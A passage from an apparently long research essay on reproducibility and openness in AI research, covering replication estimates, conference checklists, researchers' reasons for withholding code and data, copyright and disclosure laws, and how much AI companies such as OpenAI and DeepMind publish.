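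*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), however, cites an attempt by the researcher Edward Raff to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%, nearly twice the rate that Gundersen and colleagues managed from data alone. He reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors helped him and 4% of those whose authors did not reply, although authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results were sound.

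Gundersen and colleagues point out that Raff worked over several years on a narrower range of methods, and so got better at reproducing them. That seems right, and it suggests that code mostly reduces the time and expertise needed. A reviewer with a week usually needs the code, even if an expert with years to spare can often do without it. Language models may help reviewers manage without it too. *Position* reports that the system in *Paper2Code*, which writes a program from the text of a paper, replicated about 45% of the results on a public test, and models have become much better at programming since 2025.

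Even a perfect rebuild can fail to reveal an error that is obvious in the original program. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica describes how the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Four studies with public code and data claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple and much older method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran all four and got the same rankings.

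They then found that all four studies had let information leak from the test data into the training. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the model was no longer being tested on unseen cases. After they corrected the errors, the complex model still performed better in only one of the four studies. None of the errors were visible in the papers. All four studies would have passed a reproducibility check that only compared the numbers.

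### How many papers could others reproduce?

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* combines its count with those replication rates to estimate how much of the literature others could reproduce. In 2024, 64% of papers had both code and open data, and the team assumes that 86% of these would replicate. Another 27% had only open data, and it assumes 33% for those:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

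By this calculation, an estimated 64% of papers from 2024 could be reproduced, compared with 28% from 2014. The 2024 figure matches the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence. The remaining 9% of papers in 2024 used no open data. The team had no replication rate for them, so the calculation in effect treats them all as impossible to reproduce.

The 86% is the weakest figure because it rests on only seven papers. If one more of them had failed, the rate would have been 71% and the estimate for 2024 would have dropped to about 55%. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is 49% to 97% for 6 successes out of 7 and 15% to 58% for 5 out of 15. The 2024 estimate would be 35% with both rates at the bottom of their intervals and 78% with both at the top. Both samples are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, so a fairer range is about 40% to 74%.

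That range accounts only for sampling error. The seven papers may also be unrepresentative of 2024, because they were among the most cited of their time and came from years when sharing code was rare. Now that most authors claim to share code, many probably do it less carefully than the few who shared it then. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study that reproduced only 25% of eight language-processing papers with open code and data. On the other hand, Gundersen and colleagues often ran out of time in their own study, and a longer attempt might have reproduced more.

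The true figure for 2024 is therefore more likely to be below 64% than above it. The rise since 2014 is much more certain, because the 2024 estimate is higher than the 2014 estimate for any pair of rates in which code helps.

### Did checklists cause the change?

A reproducibility checklist is a form on which authors state whether their paper includes code, hardware details, error bars and so on. NeurIPS began requiring one in 2019, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR suggested a reproducibility statement in 2022 but didn't require it.

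Pineau had seen the problem at McGill University, where her students could not get another lab's method to work. After reading a lot of code and writing to the authors, they found that they needed some "creative manipulations" to get near the published results. She and her colleagues compare the checklist to those that pilots and surgeons use, and note that reporting checklists have made medical trial reports more complete. Filling in a form takes authors little effort, and it did not seem to deter them from submitting, since NeurIPS submissions rose by nearly 40% that year.

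Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Reviewers said in 5,298 cases that a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, there was no code and the reviewer wished there had been. Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them assess the paper.

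These figures support asking for code more than they support the checklist. Under a policy introduced in the same year, NeurIPS expected code with accepted papers but did not require it. ICML also began encouraging code in 2019, four years before it had a checklist, and reached 67%. Checklist answers are not always reliable. About 40% of NeurIPS authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, but for more than a quarter of those papers no reviewer confirmed it. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

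*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* tests the effect of checklists more directly. For each of seven items at each of five conferences, the team fitted one straight line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after. If checklists worked, the second line should usually be steeper, but it was steeper in only 15 of 35 cases. If each case were a coin toss, at least 15 would be steeper 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so the result gives no sign that checklists sped up progress.

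The table shows two of the seven items, with the change in percentage points per year.

| Conference | Checklist or guideline | Code, before | Code, after | Hardware, before | Hardware, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| ICLR | 2022 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.4 |

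Code sharing was already growing by about five points a year at all five conferences before they introduced the forms, and afterwards it sped up only at IJCAI, and only slightly. Hardware reporting was the exception, as its growth sped up at all five. This makes sense because naming a processor takes one sentence, and an author who forgot to do so will probably add it when filling in a form that includes it. Preparing code for release can take weeks, and authors who leave it out usually haven't forgotten it.

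The test would miss the effect of a checklist that raised sharing all at once in its first year and then let it grow at the old pace, because the slope would not change. The jump at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2019 could be such an effect. Growth also has to slow as a figure nears 100%, which biases the test against finding an effect on open datasets. At ICML, the "after" line is based on only two years.

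Some of the 35 cases were also not a fair test, because not every conference's form asked about every item. In the 26 cases where the form did ask, 12 lines got steeper, which is still under half. NeurIPS, which has the oldest checklist, did best, with five of its seven lines getting steeper. The exceptions were code and open datasets.

Checklists probably got authors to write down more details, and they may have caused a one-time rise in code sharing at NeurIPS. But they did not start the trend towards sharing code, which the team credits to a broader movement towards open science. Authors also had a selfish reason to share. *Position* found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without, though better papers may be more likely to come with code.

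### Papers with company authors

Among AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2014 and 2016, purely academic papers were slightly ahead of those with at least one company author on six of the seven items, including code (10.9% against 9.9%) and open datasets (67.9% against 63.3%). From 2018 onwards, papers with a company author were ahead on more items than they were behind.

Over the whole period, the team compared academic and company-affiliated papers 378 times, once for each item, conference and year with data. Academic papers were ahead in 177 comparisons, company-affiliated papers in 200, and one was a tie. The team concludes that there is no systematic difference, but the totals are close partly because they combine early years, when academics led, with later years, when they trailed.

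Companies seem to have caught up with academia on describing their experiments but not quite on sharing code, a difference the overall score doesn't show. In 2024, academic papers were more likely to share code at all five conferences, while company-affiliated papers were more likely to use an open dataset at four of them. The comparisons show only which group was ahead, so the gap in code could be small. At NeurIPS 2019, company authors often left code out of their first submission and added it after the conference accepted the paper.

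Meanwhile, the share of papers with a company author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The team suggests that a selection effect connects the two trends, in which an average changes because the membership of a group changes. Suppose a company publishes ten papers a year, five of them with code. It then withholds the five closest to its products, only one of which has code. It now publishes five papers, four with code, so its sharing rate has risen from 50% to 80% even though it releases less code than before.

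On this account, the papers companies still publish are essentially academic work by people with academic habits, on subjects where the code no longer gives the company an advantage. If so, conference papers are a poor guide to how open companies are, because the count leaves out work that companies never publish. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the dates very well. Company-affiliated papers pulled ahead in 2018, when their share of the conferences was at or near its peak, so companies withdrawing their most valuable work could explain why the lead lasted but not how it began.

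The classification also counts a paper with nine university authors and one company author as a company paper, so the university authors may have written and released the code. The team wanted to examine papers written entirely inside companies, but the hand-labelled set contained only 11 of them, too few to test whether the language model could identify them.

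## Why do researchers keep code and data back when misuse is not the worry?

Researchers keep code and data back mostly because preparing them for release takes time and earns little credit. Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, asked machine learning researchers what had influenced them against releasing code, and 78% named the time it takes to clean up and document it, while only 32% named the advantage it might give competitors. Training data brings further problems because the group that collected it often doesn't own it, and the people who appear in it may never have agreed to its release.

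### What held people back in 2010

Stodden drew the survey sample from the 1,758 people who had registered for NIPS (now NeurIPS) up to 2008. The survey covered only those with American university addresses, so that everyone faced the same copyright and patent law. This restriction excluded company researchers. The survey reached 593 people, and 134 (23%) replied. Nine in ten respondents were men, and 42% were doctoral students.

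Each person thought back to one real decision, whether to share the code and data behind their latest NIPS paper. They rated more than thirty factors on a seven-point scale, from a very strong influence to share to a very strong influence not to. These were the commonest reasons for sharing:

| Reason to share | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging scientific advancement | 91% | 82% |
| Encouraging others to share | 90% | 79% |
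| Being a good community member | 87% | 80% |
| Publicity | 85% | 74% |
| Improving the calibre of research | 84% | 74% |
| Setting a standard for the field | 82% | 77% |
| Getting others to work on the problem | 81% | 80% |

And these were the commonest reasons for withholding:

| Reason not to share | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clean up and document | 78% | 56% |
| Dealing with users' questions | 52% | 34% |
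| Possible use without citation | 45% | 44% |
| Patents and other intellectual property | 40% | not asked |
| Legal barriers such as copyright | 34% | 41% |
| Advantage to competitors | 32% | 34% |
| Loss of future publications | 31% | 36% |
| Time to check privacy and similar concerns | not asked | 39% |

Much of the earlier sociology of science had predicted that self-interest would determine whether scientists shared their work. Stodden concluded that people did withhold work for private reasons, but that their reasons for sharing it were communal.

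The questionnaire itself probably produced some of that contrast. Stodden classed six factors as purely communal, and most of them seem unlikely reasons to withhold anything. No respondent, for example, claimed to keep code back in order to be a good community member. The drawbacks of sharing were mostly classed as private incentives. A researcher who withheld brain scans to protect the patients could only tick the item about the time it takes to check privacy, which Stodden counted as private. Stodden also counted publicity as private, but it came fourth among the reasons for sharing code. A safer reading is that researchers thought releasing code and data was good for the field and a nuisance for them.

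Stodden's list of reasons for withholding code did not include misuse. The closest item was the possibility that someone would use the code commercially, which 28% gave as a reason. Stodden based the list on earlier research, interviews and a pilot survey, so the omission suggests that few machine learning researchers were bringing up misuse at the time.

Respondents may also have overstated how much they share, as Stodden acknowledges. While 81% said they had put at least some code online, Stodden found code on only 30% of their personal websites. For data, the figures were 84% and 20%. Part of the gap must come from material on lab pages and in public archives, where Stodden did not look. Respondents were probably also keener on openness than their colleagues, since 89% of those who answered the question about receiving the finished paper asked for a copy.

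### Time is partly a matter of credit

One respondent wrote that the work of cleaning up, documenting and supporting code outweighed everything else so heavily that Stodden should read the answer on a logarithmic scale. But scientists do other tedious work, such as formatting references and writing grant reports, when their careers depend on it. Stodden therefore takes the complaint about time as a sign that universities, funders and reviewers did not reward this work. Few journals required researchers to share code either. Of those examined in 2012, 79% had no policy on code and under 4% made sharing it a condition of publication, according to Stodden's lecture slides, *Reproducibility in Computational Science* (2017).

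Releasing code also creates more work later, because users write in with questions. Stodden calls this the "Newton effect", after the many queries that followed Isaac Newton's first scientific paper.

The survey compares this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. A researcher who uses other people's code but never tidies up their own to share saves weeks of work and loses little. Most respondents answered as someone in that position would, naming the good of the field as a reason to share and their own time as a reason not to.

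Stodden also compared the 44 people who had code or data on their websites with the 90 who had none. Half of the non-sharers worried that others would use their data without citing them, against 29% of the sharers (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that fear of losing credit separates the two groups, because it was the only one of 25 such comparisons to pass the usual significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. Most people in both groups gave time as a reason to withhold code (82% of non-sharers and 71% of sharers). Senior researchers were more likely to share, perhaps because they had assistants to tidy their code and data.

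Patents also gave American universities a reason to be cautious about sharing. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, they own the inventions from their federally funded research and are expected to help commercialise them through patents. Posting a program can make it harder to patent, which helps explain why 40% of respondents mentioned patents.

These findings are dated. When the survey was done, GitHub was new and NeurIPS was still a decade away from asking for code. More recent surveys cover science in general, so they are less informative about AI, but researchers still complain about credit. *The State of Open Data 2025* surveyed more than 4,700 researchers in 151 countries. It found that 81% supported open data, but 69% said that researchers got too little credit for sharing it, a modest improvement since 2020.

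Researchers support open data more as a principle than as a legal requirement. Between 2016 and 2025, strong support for a national mandate fell from 63% to 27% in Australia and from 65% to 39% in Brazil. These were the steepest falls, and the survey's organisers attributed the decline to practical difficulties researchers had when they tried to comply.

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, asked 868 scientists who program how often they publish their code. Nearly 80% did so at least sometimes, but only 22% always did. Nearly all respondents worked in the United States, and just 57 were in computing. The team recruited through mailing lists, several of which were for people interested in research software, so the true rates of publishing code are probably lower.

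In the same survey, fewer than one in ten respondents said that scientists outside their own group reused their code most of the time or always, which may be why the effort of sharing it can seem wasted. Researchers don't always hear about it when others reuse their code, however. About a fifth had not heard of any of four standard programming practices, which included testing and keeping a record of changes. Code written without these practices takes longer to make presentable.

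Language models should be reducing the time that sharing takes, since they write documentation well. In the open data survey, the share of researchers using AI to write metadata (the descriptions that accompany a dataset) rose from 16% to 25% in a year. This help makes sharing less work, but it doesn't increase the rewards for doing it.

### Why training data is harder to release

In Stodden's 2010 survey, preparation time was a smaller obstacle to sharing data than to sharing code, but legal barriers were a bigger one. Stodden suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the law. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1991 that nobody can own a raw fact, though copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts.

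That helps a group that wants to release a table of temperatures, but not one whose training data consists of novels, news articles or photographs, because each of those is somebody's work. Much of the training data for today's language and image models is of this kind, so misunderstanding of the law explains less of the reluctance to share than it might have in 2010.

American privacy law restricts the release of medical and student records, and university ethics boards restrict data about research participants. Stodden also examined the terms of use attached to 30,090 uploads in a Harvard social science archive. The conditions depositors added mostly protected research subjects' confidentiality or barred users from passing the data on. These depositors were restricting access for other people's sake, which suggests that self-interest isn't the only reason researchers withhold data.

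Stodden's slides mention several compromises: limiting who gets access, encrypting the data, letting outsiders run restricted queries, and releasing simulated data. The rhino group could strip the camera locations from its photographs, or run other researchers' programs on the photographs and send back only the scores. Each of these compromises makes the data less useful for finding mistakes.

AI researchers care about consent. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the use of data without consent was among the three harms that respondents picked most often in University College London's 2024 survey. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* puts the share who picked it at 65%, second only to misinformation. The survey also found that academics' views on how free companies should be to train on public material were close to the British public's, and that researchers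 in industry were only slightly more permissive.

Distrust of AI companies could also easily lead researchers to keep data back. Oxford University Press found in 2024 that only 8% of researchers trusted AI companies not to use their research data without permission, according to UKSG's *Researchers find AI an essential part of the research journey* (2024). The survey covered all fields and did not ask whether distrust had led anyone to withhold data. But once a dataset is public, any company can download it. A licence may forbid commercial training, but the researcher has little chance of finding out who ignored it.

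Researchers can also benefit from keeping good data to themselves. One of Stodden's respondents, describing recordings from animals, said that data becomes "a bargaining token" because theorists want early access to it and the experimenters who hold it can ask for a say in the research in return. Another said that good data is so hard to collect that other people and organisations always have a stake in it. Sharing the data then requires their agreement too.

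Some datasets are also hard to share because of their size. At two megabytes each, the rhino group's 200,000 photographs come to 400 gigabytes, which is awkward but manageable to host on a university web page. Meta reported training Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At roughly four bytes each, that is about 60 terabytes of text. Few outsiders could store that much, let alone read it, so a developer that released everything would still need to supply tools for searching it.

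### Copyright suits and disclosure laws

The first major American rulings on training generative models with books came in June 2025, though neither binds other courts. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He held that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that the model harmed the market for their books. He thought that authors with better evidence would often win.

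Under these rulings, much depends on which works a developer copied and where it got the copies, and a claimant can learn both from a published list of training data. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a developer to say as little as possible, even if the developer expects to win.

Meta may have stopped listing its training sources because of a lawsuit. In February 2023, its paper on the first LLaMA model listed the training data source by source, including Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Writers who sued Meta that July cited the list in their complaint. Less than two weeks after they sued, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its sources only as a new mix of publicly available data. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, since Meta also had rivals to think about.

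Legislators have started to demand more disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This rule has applied to new models, including open-weight ones, since August 2025. Under the official template, developers list their main datasets and, for text and images collected from the web, the 10% of sites that supplied the most content. Smaller firms can list fewer sites.

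California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative systems offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets, including:

- their sources or owners, and roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data

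Both laws require only a description of the training data, so a developer can fully comply without releasing any of it. A novelist might learn that a company collected text from a particular website, but not whether it collected her book. The descriptions are nearly useless to a researcher who wants to check whether test questions were in the training data.

People who want the data opened have some good replies to the argument from legal risk. Secrecy offers limited protection once a case is under way, because a court can order a developer to hand over its records. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell honest developers from dishonest ones. The scientific objection is that others can't check the work, and one of Stodden's respondents said bluntly that "if it's not open and verifiable by others, it's not science".

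The most practical response is to train on material that anyone may share. In 2025 the non-profit group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences, and trained two small language models on it that performed about as well as Meta's early models of the same size. This shows that a fully open dataset can support a decent model, but not that one could support a leading model. The approach also doesn't help in fields such as medicine, where the obstacle is privacy.

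### The fear of being overtaken

Stodden also asked people how many of their papers others had "scooped" by publishing first. Of the 103 who answered, 53 thought it had happened at least once and 31 more than once. Respondents were accordingly much more cautious before publication than after. While 74% were comfortable posting code after publication, only 21% would post it before. For data, the figures were 67% and 13%. Only 21% would post unpublished ideas.

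In 2010 a rival who heard about a promising idea still needed months to work it out. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, argued in a series of posts on 8 September that this delay is disappearing. He says AI tools have made so many problems easy that promising problems are now scarcer than the means of solving them, and that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI-driven effort to finish it first. Mathematicians may respond by no longer telling each other what they are working on, which Tao thinks would reverse centuries of open science. Willison (2026) quotes another passage, in which Tao compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it renews.

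Tao was writing during a dispute. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster had just announced a breakthrough with Levent Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an idealised, frictionless fluid. They had shown that such a flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Buckmaster also made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. The next day OpenAI announced a similar result, obtained with an internal model, for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, called the controversy a wake-up call and urged scientists to organise a joint response quickly.

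Tao's argument assumes only that a well-equipped rival could overtake a project after hearing of it and that other mathematicians have noticed this, so it doesn't depend on whether the allegations are true. We can't tell from one week's events how many mathematicians have stopped talking about their work.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to AI research. Unlike proofs, most machine learning ideas need experiments, which take time and hardware even when an AI system writes all the code. That should slow down a rival university group, but it would slow a large company less, because the company has far more hardware than the academics whose idea it is testing.

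The traditional defence against being scooped is to publish sooner. In Stodden's survey, 64% said that being first to release code in an area was a reason to share it, and the date on an online post can settle a dispute over who did the work first. But posting early protects only the work already done. If someone with a better model could easily complete the remaining steps, posting a partial result shows them where to start.

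## How much do AI companies publish?

Most AI start-ups have never led a research paper, and since about 2023 the large laboratories have become more selective about what they release. They still publish long documents with new models, but these describe what a model can do in far more detail than how it was made. In the 2019 survey, industry researchers felt about as strongly as academics that methods and results must be public, but their employers usually decide what is released.

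### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* reproduces the founders' announcement, which promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". The founders also said they would share any patents with the world. Encouragement is only a 3 out of 5 on the survey's scale, so even in 2015 OpenAI did not commit to releasing everything.

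Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led its research, privately wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

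OpenAI published freely for a while. When it had 60 researchers and engineers, it described itself as a non-profit research company that published at the top machine learning conferences and gave away software tools. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

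OpenAI's 2018 charter didn't list competition as a reason to publish less. But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method and the make-up of its dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was a more important reason than safety for the time being, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in the past.

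The GPT-4 report contained results and a high-level description of methods. OpenAI trained a Transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict the next fragment of text, then adjusted it using human feedback. The report left out a detailed description of the methods, which two-thirds of researchers surveyed in 2019 thought their colleagues must always share.

OpenAI has not simply released less each year, as four of its language models illustrate.

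| Model | Size and design | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Described, with a sample released | Released in stages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Main sources listed, with proportions | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Described in a sentence | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Published | Described in general terms | Released |

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may use and alter them, including commercially. OpenAI published the number of layers and the computing time used to train the larger model, about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In October it added versions that sort text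 according to a safety policy the user writes.

OpenAI withheld the training data and training code for gpt-oss, so the model could reach the lowest class of *The Model Openness Framework* at best. OpenAI had told readers more about the data behind GPT-3, even though they could not download that model. A company also loses less by releasing weights when others already offer comparable models for download, and OpenAI continued to sell its flagship models only as a service.

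The charter's other prediction has held up fairly well, since OpenAI has opened new outlets for safety research. One is a blog it compares to a lab notebook. *Hello World*, the opening post, says the company will use the blog for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. In November 2026 OpenAI also released figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, over time. Mowshowitz (2026) called that release an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an otherwise critical commentary.

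### DeepMind's embargo

Other companies also became less open. For about ten years, technology firms had hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and universities built on what they published. But by February 2024, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, leading firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Semafor attributed the change to the race to make money from AI after ChatGPT.

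Google DeepMind's publication rules are the best documented. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal vetting and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the rules made it especially hard to publish work that might reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in the company's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the field.

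Holding back research on a model's flaws can keep customers from avoiding them, whereas holding back a new training technique keeps rivals from copying it. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals' models, and another on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which might have looked like an attack on a competitor. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, and the number of papers DeepMind has delayed or stopped is not public.

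Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks research and engineering jobs from public information, found that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules, and its researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to people who care about research.

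Some researchers may have left mainly for the freedom to publish, but the figures give this little support. Anthropic was the most popular destination, taking a quarter of those who left in the past year, and it is not known for publishing its training methods. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish would more likely have gone to a university. The three current and two former employees who explained the departures to Nolan mentioned rivals' pay, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. A better-supported complaint is that the job had changed. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and then had to build products for Google.

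### AlphaFold 3 and its missing code

On 8 May 2024, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2 with its paper in 2021, but it withheld the code of AlphaFold 3. Readers instead got pseudocode and a free website where they could run a small number of non-commercial predictions a day. They could not use the website to test how a protein would bind to a new drug of their own.

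Within days, biologists were circulating a letter of protest to *Nature*, and more than 1,000 people signed it. They objected that scientists could not properly test the claims or build on them, and that the journal had not enforced its own policy on code. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who helped write the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and said he had asked for the code but never received it.

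Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science programme, said DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's business. *Nature*'s editors wrote in an editorial that private companies pay for most of the world's research and publish little of it in journals. They preferred such work to be peer reviewed, even if that meant making an exception to the usual rules.

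The argument for publishing papers without code is reasonable up to a point, because a paper with pseudocode is more useful than a press release. But peer review adds less than it seems to when the reviewers can't run the program, and a journal that exempts famous companies from sharing code has little leverage left to require it.

The protest probably led DeepMind to promise, on 13 May, that it would release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November, again for non-commercial use. Academics could apply for the weights, which Google granted at its discretion. By then several groups, including the start-up Chai Discovery and the Chinese company Baidu, had built similar systems. Within days, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could use as well.

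A detailed description was enough for well-equipped teams to rebuild the system in a few months, which supports the view of the 2019 respondents who cared more about descriptions than code. The quick rebuild also suggests that withholding the code gave Isomorphic a short head start over rich competitors and mostly delayed biologists who could not train such a model themselves.

### Start-ups that have never led a paper

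AlphaFold 3 came with a paper, but the most valuable AI startups publish very little research. The 2026 preprint *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* looked for papers from every AI "unicorn", a private company valued at more than $1 billion. John Ioannidis, a Stanford University researcher who studies how science is done, wrote it with colleagues to find out whether AI companies followed the same pattern as the blood-testing company Theranos. In 2015, he had been among the first to point out that Theranos had no peer-reviewed research behind its claims, which later turned out to be fraudulent.

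The team identified 317 companies that existed at some point from 1998 to 2025. It then collected journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which someone from one of these companies held a leading place in the author list, such as first author. This is stricter than the conference count described earlier, in which one company author among ten was enough.

The main results come from a Chinese news report on the preprint, 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"):

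- More than half the companies had no qualifying paper at all.
- The rest had 2,077 between them, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints.
- The top 5% of companies, about 16 firms, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%.
- Only eight people at OpenAI, out of about 4,500 employees, had five or more qualifying papers.
- The companies' papers made up about one in a thousand of all AI papers published in 2025.

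The last figure is weak evidence that these companies withhold research. Universities around the world produce so many AI papers that a few hundred companies could never account for much of the total. Many unicorns also sell products built on other companies' models, such as scheduling software with a chatbot, and may have no research to report. It would be more informative to know how many of the companies that claim a technical breakthrough have published evidence for it.

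Ioannidis's team also did not track blog posts and technical reports, two of the main ways AI companies report their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told 许 that start-ups prefer to announce models this way, sometimes with code or data attached, because peer review can take months or years. A company could release its model weights, code and a 50-page report on its own website and still appear in the study never to have published. For Ghosh, the important question is whether a company releases enough for others to verify the work and build on it.

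The study also leaves out the laboratories of large listed companies, because a unicorn is by definition private. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all led many papers. The study is therefore good evidence that few start-ups contribute to the ordinary scientific literature, but much weaker evidence of how secretive the AI industry is as a whole.

### What companies disclose about their models

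The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts information wherever a company makes it public, including in blog posts. Its Stanford-led team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model. They cover how the company built the model (including the data, computing power and methods), the model itself, and what happens once people use it. A company gets a point for each satisfactory answer, and can supply information and dispute its score.

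Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) reports that companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

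The fall is partly due to a change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition added four companies, all with low scores, and dropped five from 2024, including the open-science project BigCode, which had come first with 85. Nine companies appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
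| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine companies fell from 55 to 49, only about a third of the headline drop. It would have fallen further without IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses. Seven of the nine scored lower, and the median fell from 55 to 41. The team had also replaced many of the questions, some with harder ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that a company discloses less than it used to. The decline is probably real for Meta and Mistral, whose scores fell by 29 and 37 points, but for Amazon or Anthropic it could easily be due to the new questions.

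Meta and Mistral are at the bottom of the index, though both are known for open-weight models. The index gives only some credit for releasing weights, and most of its questions are about things outsiders can learn only if the company tells them.

AI companies have disclosed more about their methods than about their data. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023, ten companies earned 48% of the available points for methods and 20% of those for data. The questions on methods were fairly easy, such as what stages the training had, and a company could earn all of those points without giving enough detail for anyone to rebuild its model. Most of the points for data required only a description of the data, not its release.

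### Who decides what outside evaluators publish?

A company that won't publish its evidence can show it to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. In October 2026 it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

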